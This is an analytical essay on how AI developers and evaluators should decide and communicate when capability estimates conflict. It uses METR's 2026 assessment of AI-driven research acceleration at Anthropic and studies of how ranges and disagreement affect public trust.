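One rule is to average the chances. With equal weights on A and B, the average is 45%, and the company should act if a missed crossing would be more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. This rule minimizes expected harm if the weights are right, but the decision can depend on weights that nobody can justify. If the two errors are equally bad, the company should act only if B deserves more than 60% of the weight.

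Averaging the estimates, instead of each method's probability that the threshold has been crossed, would be a mistake. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, and two very precise, equally credible methods give estimates of a 1.5-fold and a 2.3-fold increase. The average estimate, 1.9, is below the threshold, but the probability that the threshold has been crossed is 50%.

A more cautious company could act whenever any credible method favours acting. B alone would then be enough if acting needlessly and failing to act when needed were equally bad. But false alarms become more likely as the list of methods grows. If each of ten methods has a 10% chance of a false alarm and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 65%. Someone also has to decide which methods are credible, and anyone who opposes acting has a reason to exclude B. Fixing the list in advance,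 as some fisheries scientists recommend, reduces that temptation.

Planning for the worst case leaves out the probabilities. The company compares the worst result of acting, a false alarm, with the worst result of not acting, a missed crossing, and acts whenever a crossing is possible and M is larger than F. This has some appeal if the harm is irreversible and nobody trusts the probabilities. But with a 1% chance of a crossing and M = 5F, the expected loss is 0.99F from acting and only 0.05F from not acting. No evaluation can reduce the chance of a crossing to zero, so under this rule the company could never relax its safeguards.

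Finally, the company can put off the decision and measure. Suppose a perfect measurement takes three months, both kinds of cost build up evenly over ten months, and the chance of a crossing is 45%. The average costs are then:

| Policy | M = F | M = 5F |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing for ten months | 0.45F | 2.25F |
| Keep safeguards for ten months | 0.55F | 0.55F |
| Wait for the measurement, then decide | 0.14F | 0.68F |
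| Keep safeguards during the measurement, then decide | 0.17F | 0.17F |

Measuring is valuable in both columns, but when a missed crossing would do serious harm, waiting without safeguards is worse than keeping them for the whole period without measuring. Real measurements are also imperfect, and the company may find after three months that the estimate is still close to the threshold. The last policy assumes that the company can easily remove the safeguards if they turn out to be unnecessary.

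### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic faced such a decision in 2026. According to Rodriguez, the company's threshold is reached when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Before crossing it, Anthropic plans to have made its AI systems harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

This threshold specifies both a pace and its cause, so a company that doubled its pace by hiring people and buying chips would not meet it. The cause matters because AI systems that speed up research help produce better AI systems, which can speed up research further.

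In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the threshold for the automation of AI research.

Anthropic said in August that AI was making its internal research significantly faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of that work. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems.

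In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi. The card also included a summary by METR (2026), which had tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks during ten business days of access. METR asked whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic and whether Opus 5.5 would do so. It did not aim to check compliance with any particular threshold. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

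By late September, the public knew that the speed-up was probably at least 1.5 and that Anthropic believed it was below 2. Those statements are compatible, but they didn't show how close the company was to its safety threshold.

### What METR saw

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October. According to the passages Zvi quotes, it saw benchmark scores for unreleased AI systems, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, measures of training compute, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

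The main public evidence is the faster growth of the AECI. METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes a doubling. If one treats the interval as a probability distribution with a median of 1.9, the chance that growth has at least doubled is about 40%. That is well above the 17% bar but below the 50% bar, so people who accept the same statistics could still disagree about whether to act.

METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks, and with some AI systems left out. Rodriguez reports that almost every version gave around 2. This makes it unlikely that one arbitrary choice produced the result. But the variants mostly reuse the same scores, so a flaw in the index could affect all of them.

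METR also used the interviews and the other internal data to reach its overall judgement of about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. The baseline was Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks between March 2024 and October 2025. The range is wider than the interval for the AECI, as it should be if METR also allowed for structural uncertainty. The judgement doesn't cover messier work, where Naam argues from company data that progress has been slower.

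Most of the people on METR's project gave the estimate of about 2, but there was considerable disagreement within the team, according to METR's text, which is available in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR had thought any marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, now says he was seriously wrong.

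The estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the index focuses on checkable tasks, Anthropic may have started slowly, and METR may have underrated causes other than AI. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the practical effects of AI. In mathematics, for example, METR observed that scores were not rising much faster even as AI systems began to solve famous open problems.

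### Internal systems and the jump at Mythos

Anthropic has newer AI systems than its latest public ones. The Indian Express lists three unreleased systems in METR's assessment, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. Unreleased systems account for the rise in the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

It is right to include unreleased systems here because this threshold concerns how fast research is going inside Anthropic, where staff can use an AI system months before customers can. An estimate from public systems alone would be more useful to customers and easier for outsiders to check, but it would describe an earlier stage of the company's work.

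Scores from the unreleased systems also help to show whether there was only a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways to test this. The internal scores fit a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, but not a jump followed by the old slope.

The philosopher Toby Ord offers a similar reading, which Rodriguez considers the strongest objection to METR's result. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord gets an acceleration of only about 1.4.

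The sizes involved are plausible. On dprkay's reading of the chart, the AECI has recently been growing by about 29 points a year, which would put the earlier rate at about 15. Growth at 1.4 times the earlier rate would be 21 points a year, leaving about 8 points over one year for the jump. One essay roughly estimated Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 at 8 points too.

The jump is real progress, so it should count when comparing last year's gains with those of earlier years. But it is weak evidence about next year's pace, and if it came from a larger training run, AI did not cause most of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This weakens Ord's explanation but does not refute it, because a company can increase its compute steadily over several years and still use it for an unusually large run in one of them.

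Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replies that METR reached its conclusion mainly for reasons other than the test scores, which are the only part of its reasoning that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

Comparing Anthropic with other developers also makes the acceleration look smaller. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic may have been catching up, in which case its earlier pace was unusually slow and the ratio of 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or rivals may have tuned their AI systems more closely to the benchmarks, in which case their earlier scores overstate their real progress and measuring Anthropic against them understates its acceleration.

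The choice of baseline can matter a great deal. If rivals had been improving a third faster than Anthropic before October 2025, using their pace as the baseline would reduce 1.9 to about 1.4. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data on this point expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but says he ended up convinced that the result was right.

### The part that AI caused

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it stresses that this figure is very uncertain. It believes other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

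If steady growth in computing power produces steady progress, computing power can explain an acceleration only if its growth speeds up. METR could therefore rule out training compute as the cause of the acceleration even though Anthropic was using more of it each year.

The speedup implied by AI's 80% share of the acceleration depends on the baseline. Set the earlier pace at 1 and the current one at x. Without AI's share of the increase, the pace would be 1 + 0.2(x − 1). If x is 2, this comes to 1.2, so AI has made progress 2/1.2, or about 1.67, times as fast as it would otherwise be. By this measure, a company whose overall pace has exactly doubled is still some way below a doubling caused by AI.

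The table gives three ways to interpret a doubling. The last column is based on the assumptions that the true value has a 10% chance of falling on each side of METR's range of 1.3 to 3, that the median is 2, and that the 80% share is exact.

| Meaning of "twice as fast" | Current pace required | Chance that Anthropic has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the earlier pace, whatever the cause | 2 | 50% |
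| AI's share of the increase equals the whole earlier pace | 2.25 | 35% |
| Twice the pace without AI's share of the increase | 2.67 | 18% |

All three chances are above the 17% bar, though one only just. If acting unnecessarily and failing to act when needed were equally bad, none would give a clear reason to act. The wording of the threshold therefore matters about as much as the statistics. Anthropic's August statement, which compared its research with the same research done without AI, is closest to the last row.

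That row is also the most sensitive to METR's uncertain figure for AI's share of the acceleration. If AI caused only 60% of the acceleration, the current pace would have to be 6 times the earlier one for AI to have doubled it. If AI caused half or less, it could not have doubled the pace, however fast the current pace is.

Researchers already had some help from AI in the baseline period, and correcting for that moves the estimate in the other direction. If that help made them 10% faster, the pace without any AI would have been 0.91 then and 1.11 now, and AI would have made progress 1.8 times as fast, not 1.67.

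Reports of individual productivity can't replace this calculation. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal AI system estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't carry over fully to a whole company.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, instead based his estimate on the amount of code merged at Anthropic. Contributors there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, all of Kwa's economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

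Even if Kwa is right, more output per researcher might not double the pace of progress, because experiments also need computing power and time. In a simple version of this argument, the pace is proportional to u^a, where u is the gain in researchers' output and a is between 0 and 1. With a = 0.28, a twelvefold gain doubles the pace, but a twofold gain raises it by 21%. The staff's estimate of 12 and METR's estimate of 2 could therefore both be right, and researchers' output could more than double while a company remains well below its threshold.

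### How close Anthropic was in August

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its assessment. It had read both the public version and a private version of the August report. METR agreed that the AI systems Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the company's early warning threshold.

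These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. The disagreement was about whether the warning was already due.

The public report said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it ran Anthropic's private numbers. The public sentence was true of that central estimate, but it would also have been true of an estimate of 1.3. Because 1.97 is only 0.03 below the threshold, an interval like the one for the AECI would have put the chance that the true factor was above 2 close to even. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

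Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy. She was describing November, whereas METR's review concerned the AI systems of mid-July.

### Redactions and Anthropic's reply

Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that was not public. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. The findings did depend on it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

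The redactions affect some parts of the argument more than others. People outside the company can redraw the AECI chart and argue about the jump at Mythos, but they have much less information about the 80% share, which they would need to judge whether AI itself has doubled the pace. Rodriguez reports that the hidden evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. That is a reason to give METR's judgement some weight beyond the published statistics, but outsiders still can't test it.

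Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 5 November in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though the exact amount was hard to state. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought publishing what drives the speed-up would have harmed Anthropic commercially and shown other developers how to go faster. He promised a report within weeks on the pace of progress at Anthropic and where the company stood in relation to its policy.

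Anthropic said in August that the threshold had not been crossed and gave METR 11 weeks to investigate, in effect choosing to defer and measure. If METR is right that the risk from the July systems was low, the delay probably did little harm this time. But at twice the earlier pace, AI systems improve as much in three months as they used to in six, so each such delay allows a larger change in them before anyone acts on the result.

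The case for waiting is also weaker when the safeguards would be useful even below the threshold. Protection against theft and closer monitoring have some value even if the company is at 1.7 rather than 2, so a false alarm does less harm, and a lower probability of having crossed the threshold is enough to justify acting. However, the strictest security can slow research and is hard to reverse once a company has reorganised its work around it.

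Anthropic has since changed its answer and, according to Rodriguez, states in its latest filing for a stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold. It cites both the current pace and what it expects from its next AI systems. The company says it is evaluating the implications but has not announced a response.

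## How to present the disagreement

Evaluators may worry that if they show conflicting estimates, readers will trust none of them. In experiments, people lost little trust when one source gave a range, but they usually lost more when two sources contradicted each other.

### Ranges from a single source

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people in all, on how ranges affect trust in numbers. In one, 1,122 people read a short text containing a number, such as a UK unemployment figure of 1,484,000. Some saw only the number. Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.5 out of 7 with no caveat, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence.

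Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. The team then tested a range in a live BBC News website article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%. Among 1,531 readers, those who also saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure was less certain but trusted it about as much.

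A much larger study had similar results. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies need hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10 to 34%. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. In a second study, of 2,309 UK adults, a range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source.

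The way evaluators write a range can affect readers' trust. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Adding the range to the central figure did not significantly lower trust, but giving the range alone lowered it by about a third of a standard deviation. Writing the same uncertainty as "±99,000" also lowered trust, though a similar format did not measurably lower it in the next experiment.

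Doubling or halving the width of a range also hardly changed how uncertain the number seemed to readers, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the width with. A reader who sees METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, may therefore take the interval for an ordinary margin of error. It would help to add that it runs from less than one working day to more than eight.

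These averages hide some disagreement among readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier studies in which between 25 and 49% of people saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

### Sources that contradict each other

None of those experiments involved two sources that disagree. Psychologists study disagreement by keeping the overall range of estimates the same and varying whether the experts agree. In the ambiguous version, two experts both say a treatment works for 30 to 70% of patients. In the conflicting version, one says 30% and the other says 70%.

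*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reported three studies in which people generally preferred ambiguous information to conflicting information and found conflicting sources less credible. But when the outcome was bad, they split almost evenly between the two, and when a bad outcome was very probable, they preferred conflicting information. They still found the conflicting sources less credible. One possible reason for the shift is that disagreement leaves room for hope. If so, people who want an AI system to be below a safety threshold might welcome a second estimate that disagrees with the first, without believing either one.

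In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) measured how much credibility sources lose when they disagree. They showed 100 people claims by two online bloggers about a medicine, a gamble, a share and a pair of headphones. On a scale from 0 to 100, average credibility was 41 when both bloggers gave a range of 30 to 70% and 24 when one said 30% and the other 70%. In a second experiment, with 195 people and only the medicine, the averages were 51 when the bloggers agreed and 38 when they disagreed. But 36% of the people in that experiment found the conflicting sources at least as credible as the agreeing ones.

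Who the sources are also matters. Doctors who contradicted each other got an average of 51, slightly above the 49 for sources who agreed but whose occupation people did not know. In a third experiment, restoring the sources' credibility reduced the effect of conflict on people's choices. Evaluators may be able to do the same by explaining why their estimates differ, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

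The aversion to conflict may be weaker when people see only one version. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, people overwhelmingly chose an ambiguous gamble over an equivalent conflicting one, but they treated the two alike when comparing either with a certain payment. A reader of a single report is closer to the second situation. However, each person in the first experiment by Zhu and colleagues also saw only one version, and conflict still lowered credibility.

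### What readers do with two forecasts

Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, tested disagreement between climate forecasts. They asked 130 students how far the sea would rise at Californian ports over 50 years, and gave them projections from two experts. Each student saw three pairs of projections, all covering 10 to 40 inches:

| The two projections | Average best guess | Average width of the student's own range | Confidence, out of 7 |
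|---|---|---|---|
| Both 10 to 40 inches | 25.9 inches | 23.3 inches | 4.28 |
| 10 inches and 40 inches | 25.1 inches | 21.7 inches | 3.78 |
| 10 to 25 and 25 to 40 inches | 25.2 inches | 20.1 inches | 3.98 |

The students were least confident when the experts gave contradictory exact figures, but they still guessed about 25 inches, which neither expert had suggested. The guesses had a standard deviation of only about 5 inches, so few students can have sided with either expert. A bet in the experiment rewarded guesses near the middle, which may have encouraged this. Even so, evaluators who report two estimates without averaging them should expect readers to average them, and should say plainly if the middle is not a sensible answer.

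The students also gave ranges much narrower than the 30 inches the experts' projections covered. The difference was greatest, about a third, when each expert gave a separate range. Evaluators who print two intervals side by side should therefore also state the full span they cover.

Whether the two experts used the same climate model or different ones made no significant difference. Readers of a capability report may also be indifferent to whether two estimates come from the same tasks, although this determines how much evidence their agreement provides.

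In a second study, with 937 adults, the effect was much smaller, with confidence at 4.39 for agreeing ranges and 4.23 for contradictory figures. When Benjamin and Budescu tested 30 pairs of ranges, people rated overlapping pairs much like agreement, and pairs that only touched or had a gap between them much like contradiction. But overlap doesn't entirely remove the impression of conflict. In Smithson's *Conflict and Ambiguity*, a sample of 395 adults saw conflict even when one range lay inside the other and both had the same midpoint.

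Giving an interval for only one estimate can also mislead readers. Baillon et al. (2012) found that people give extra weight to sources that express certainty, so readers could give a bare "40 hours" more weight than "16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55" because the first estimate's uncertainty is unreported.

The broadest evidence comes from *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020), which covers 48 publications with 68 experiments and 38,947 participants. Most of the harmful effects on belief or credibility came from experiments about disagreement. Gustafson and Rice report that disagreement never helped and that ranges and probabilities never did harm.

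Their own table contains an exception to each rule. In research on chemical hazards, ranges raised trust but lowered perceived expertise. In a study of electromagnetic fields, disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. Many of the experiments were also small. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) compared several kinds of uncertainty in a larger experiment with 2,247 people. Disagreement did some harm when the topic was climate change, but none when it was food labelling or dangerous machinery.

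Most of this research concerns members of the public who read a few sentences about an unfamiliar subject. Officials who use capability evaluations regularly may react differently. The results are still a reason to explain disagreement carefully, but they don't justify hiding it, since a reader who trusts a figure because the report left out a conflicting one has been misled.

### Must there be one number?

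The economist Charles Manski has long argued against what he calls incredible certitude, which is publishing exact figures based on indefensible assumptions. In one of his examples, the US Congressional Budget Office predicted in March 2010 that President Obama's health-care reforms would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave no range, although the result depended on how millions of patients, employers and insurers would respond.

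Manski argues that stronger assumptions produce a more exact but less credible answer. He recommends starting with weak assumptions, reporting the whole range of answers they allow, and then showing how much each further assumption narrows that range. The earlier bounds on GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon without cheating reflect a similar approach.

He also describes "dueling certitudes", in which experts publish exact predictions that contradict each other. Two capability methods can contradict each other in the same way if each leaves out its structural uncertainty. If both teams published the ranges that their assumptions allow, the ranges might overlap, and readers would have less reason to suspect that one team was incompetent.

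The usual objection to reporting a range is that decision-makers need one number. In a story that Manski repeats, an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a range, and Johnson answers that ranges are for cattle. The objection has some force, because a budget needs a single total and an official who receives only a wide range can choose whichever end is convenient.

A decision often depends more on the probability that a capability has passed a threshold than on the central estimate. Suppose a company must add safeguards once an AI system's time horizon passes 24 hours. The central estimate is 16 hours, and there is a 40% chance that the horizon is above 24. A company that looked only at the central estimate might wait, but given the 40% chance, it should act if a missed crossing would be more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. An evaluator who may give only one number here should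 give the 40%.

### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC reports two kinds of uncertainty separately. Likelihood is a probability, expressed in words with fixed meanings, such as "likely" (at least 66%) and "very likely" (at least 90%). Confidence, on a scale from very low to very high, describes how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* similarly distinguishes direct uncertainty about a number from indirect uncertainty about the quality of the evidence.

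The IPCC can give the two ends of a range different levels of confidence. In 2021, it judged that climate sensitivity was very likely between 2 and 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper end.

This is useful for METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, because the evidence for the lower end is much better than the evidence for the upper end. One could rate the claims like this:

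| Claim about tasks like METR's | Likelihood | Confidence | Reason for the confidence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons grew roughly exponentially from 2019 to 2025 | Very likely | High | The trend survives many changes of method |
| Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is above 8.5 hours | Likely | Medium | METR has many shorter tasks, but corrections could lower the estimate |
| Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is below 55 hours | Likely | Low | METR's longest task takes 30 hours |

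METR's interval alone would make both claims about Mythos Preview 97.5% probable. The word "likely" allows for errors that the interval leaves out. The confidence column shows why the past trend deserves more trust than the current level, and the lower limit more than the upper one.

The IPCC's scheme works less well for the upper limit. A probability with low confidence gives a decision-maker little to use, so it may be clearer to say that METR's tasks can't set an upper limit. The scheme also raises confidence when methods agree, but methods that share tasks can agree without adding much evidence. Finally, as van der Bles and colleagues note, people interpret words such as "likely" very differently, so a report should print the percentage next to the word.

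### How AI evaluators word the problem

METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", which can be misread as a guaranteed minimum. The 95% interval starts at 8.5 hours, and if it is treated as a log-normal probability distribution, the chance that the horizon is below 16 hours is about 26%. The phrase makes more sense as a statement about the test, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. A longer but clearer wording would have been "Probably between 8.5 and 55 hours, but our tasks can't measure reliably above 16".

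A bound can also hide how close an estimate is to it. Anthropic said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, without indicating that its private data implied a factor of 1.97.

A METR researcher gave a better warning elsewhere, in a January 2026 note on the time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was then 4 hours 49 minutes with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher wrote "we mean those error bars" and admitted having no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The researcher added that comparisons between AI systems are a little more certain than the individual figures, because the systems' results are correlated, but still saw little sense in caring whether a new system is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

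After Opus 4.6 came out, METR's David Rein said on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy". Joel Becker, also of METR, gave Lee a more useful description, saying that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. A reader who has never seen a confidence interval can understand that and see that more long tasks would help.

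In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute said it was too early to tell whether AI systems' cyber capability had departed from its earlier trend. That is reasonable when only a few recent systems are above the trend line. It also separates the question about the trend from what the newest systems can do, which may already matter to people who defend computer networks. But on its own, "too early to tell" is the kind of verbal caveat that reduced trust the most in the experiments. An evaluator can improve on it by giving the range of growth rates the data still allow and saying how many more results would be enough to decide.

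### What reached the public in May 2026

METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, with the notice about measurements above 16 hours, and the reaction shows how easily the meaning of a caveat can change.

*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, describes a wave of panic on Twitter. Marcus writes that even the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom he considers usually sober, worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph. People had heard the warning that METR's test was running out of hard tasks, but many treated it as further evidence of the AI system's power. The lack of hard tasks does show that Mythos Preview is strong, but the point of the warning was that it doesn't show how strong.

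Marcus stresses two other limits of the chart, that it requires only 50% success and covers only software tasks. He points out that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80% success. He also tells readers that Mythos Preview was not far from the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, another measure, which showed less dramatic progress. But he writes that the horizon is "up to sixteen hours now", which turns METR's minimum into a maximum, and he doesn't mention the interval.

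In *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, the newsletter Faster, Please! kept the warning that such measurements are noisy but changed the main claim, saying that Mythos Preview had completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours. That is a much lower bar than completing half of them. By METR's formula, an AI system with a horizon of only 3 hours and a slope of 0.6 would pass about 27% of 16-hour tasks. The newsletter also described METR's tidy, self-contained tasks as "real-world tasks".

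The Decoder did better. Its headline said that METR could barely measure Mythos, and its article gave the interval.

Three articles are too few to show what most people took away, but they suggest that the interval is more likely to be left out than the warning about noise. The chart's design may be partly responsible. METR prints the warning on the chart, but Lee found the interval for Opus 4.6 by hovering over its dot, so a screenshot could include the warning without the interval. METR could write "8.5 to 55 hours" next to the dot.

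### Four formats for the same results

Return to the invented methods A and B, which gave the newest AI system horizons of 8 and 32 hours. Call that system X, and add a result C: X completed 45% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that a company's staff gave it, with a 95% interval from 38 to 52%. Evaluators could publish these results in four ways:

| Format | What readers see | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
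| One headline with an interval | 8 hours (4 to 16) | Method B and result C |
| A combined distribution | A median of 16 hours (4.5 to 57) | The gap between A and B, the choice of weights, and result C |
| Separate estimates side by side | A: 8 hours (4 to 16); B: 32 hours (16 to 63); C: 45% (38 to 52%) | How credible each method is, and what to conclude overall |
| A range with no centre | 4 to 63 hours | Which values are more probable, who estimated what, and result C |

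The headline is the easiest format to remember but the most misleading, because someone who sees only the headline can't tell that the methods disagree. If a company must add safeguards above 24 hours, the chance that X has crossed that threshold is less than 0.1% under method A alone and 80% under method B.

If A and B are weighted equally, the combined distribution gives a 40% chance that the horizon is above 24 hours. That probability is what the company needs, if it accepts the weights. A median and an interval don't show that the distribution has two peaks, so evaluators who combine A and B should print the curve, along with the weights.

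A range with no central estimate avoids false precision, and it can work well when the range is narrow, as it usually was for the UK's published reproduction number. A range of 4 to 63 hours is too wide for this. Readers will probably look for a centre anyway, and the one they find will depend on how they calculate it. The ordinary midpoint is about 34 hours, close to method B's estimate, while the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 16 hours. Leaving out the central estimate may also reduce readers' trust somewhat, as it did in the unemployment experiment.

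Reporting the estimates separately is the best choice here. Only this format can include result C, which isn't in hours. It is also the only sensible format for figures that measure different things, such as GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores in two harnesses. Readers can also follow each method over time and see whether its estimates keep needing revision.

Its disadvantage is that A and B will seem to contradict each other, because their intervals barely touch. The evaluators can reduce this impression by explaining the likely causes of the gap, giving every estimate an interval and saying what evidence would resolve the disagreement. They should also warn readers not to take the midpoint of the two estimates. If a decision requires a single probability, they can add the 40% and the weights used to calculate it.

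New tasks could settle much of this disagreement. The evaluators could test X on 40 independent tasks of about 24 hours each. If X has a slope of 0.6, it should pass about 14 of them if method A is right and about 22 if method B is right. Luck would typically change the count by about three. METR pays people at least $50 an hour to attempt its tasks, according to Lee, so having a person complete each task once would cost at least $48,000 in total.

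### A model report

The evaluators could then publish a short report on X like this:

> Methods A and B agree that time horizons doubled about every six months from January 2024 to January 2026, but they disagree about System X, released in July 2026. Method A has few tasks longer than 16 hours, and method B relies on a formula fitted to weaker AI systems, so either could be wrong by more than its interval suggests. We have not averaged their estimates, because neither method supports a figure in the middle. Result C is about a different question. The disagreement affects one decision, because we require closer monitoring of AI systems with horizons above 24 hours. The chance that X is above this limit is less than 1% under method A and 80% under method B. We have started the monitoring because it costs little and is easy to stop. By March, we will test X on 40 new tasks of about 24 hours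 each. We expect it to pass about 14 if method A is right and about 22 if method B is right.

| Estimate | Question | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | How long are the coding tasks that X completes half the time? | 8 hours | 4 to 16 hours |
| B | The same question, answered from X's benchmark scores | 32 hours | 16 to 63 hours |
| C | What share of two-to-four-hour tasks from company staff does X complete? | 45% | 38 to 52% |
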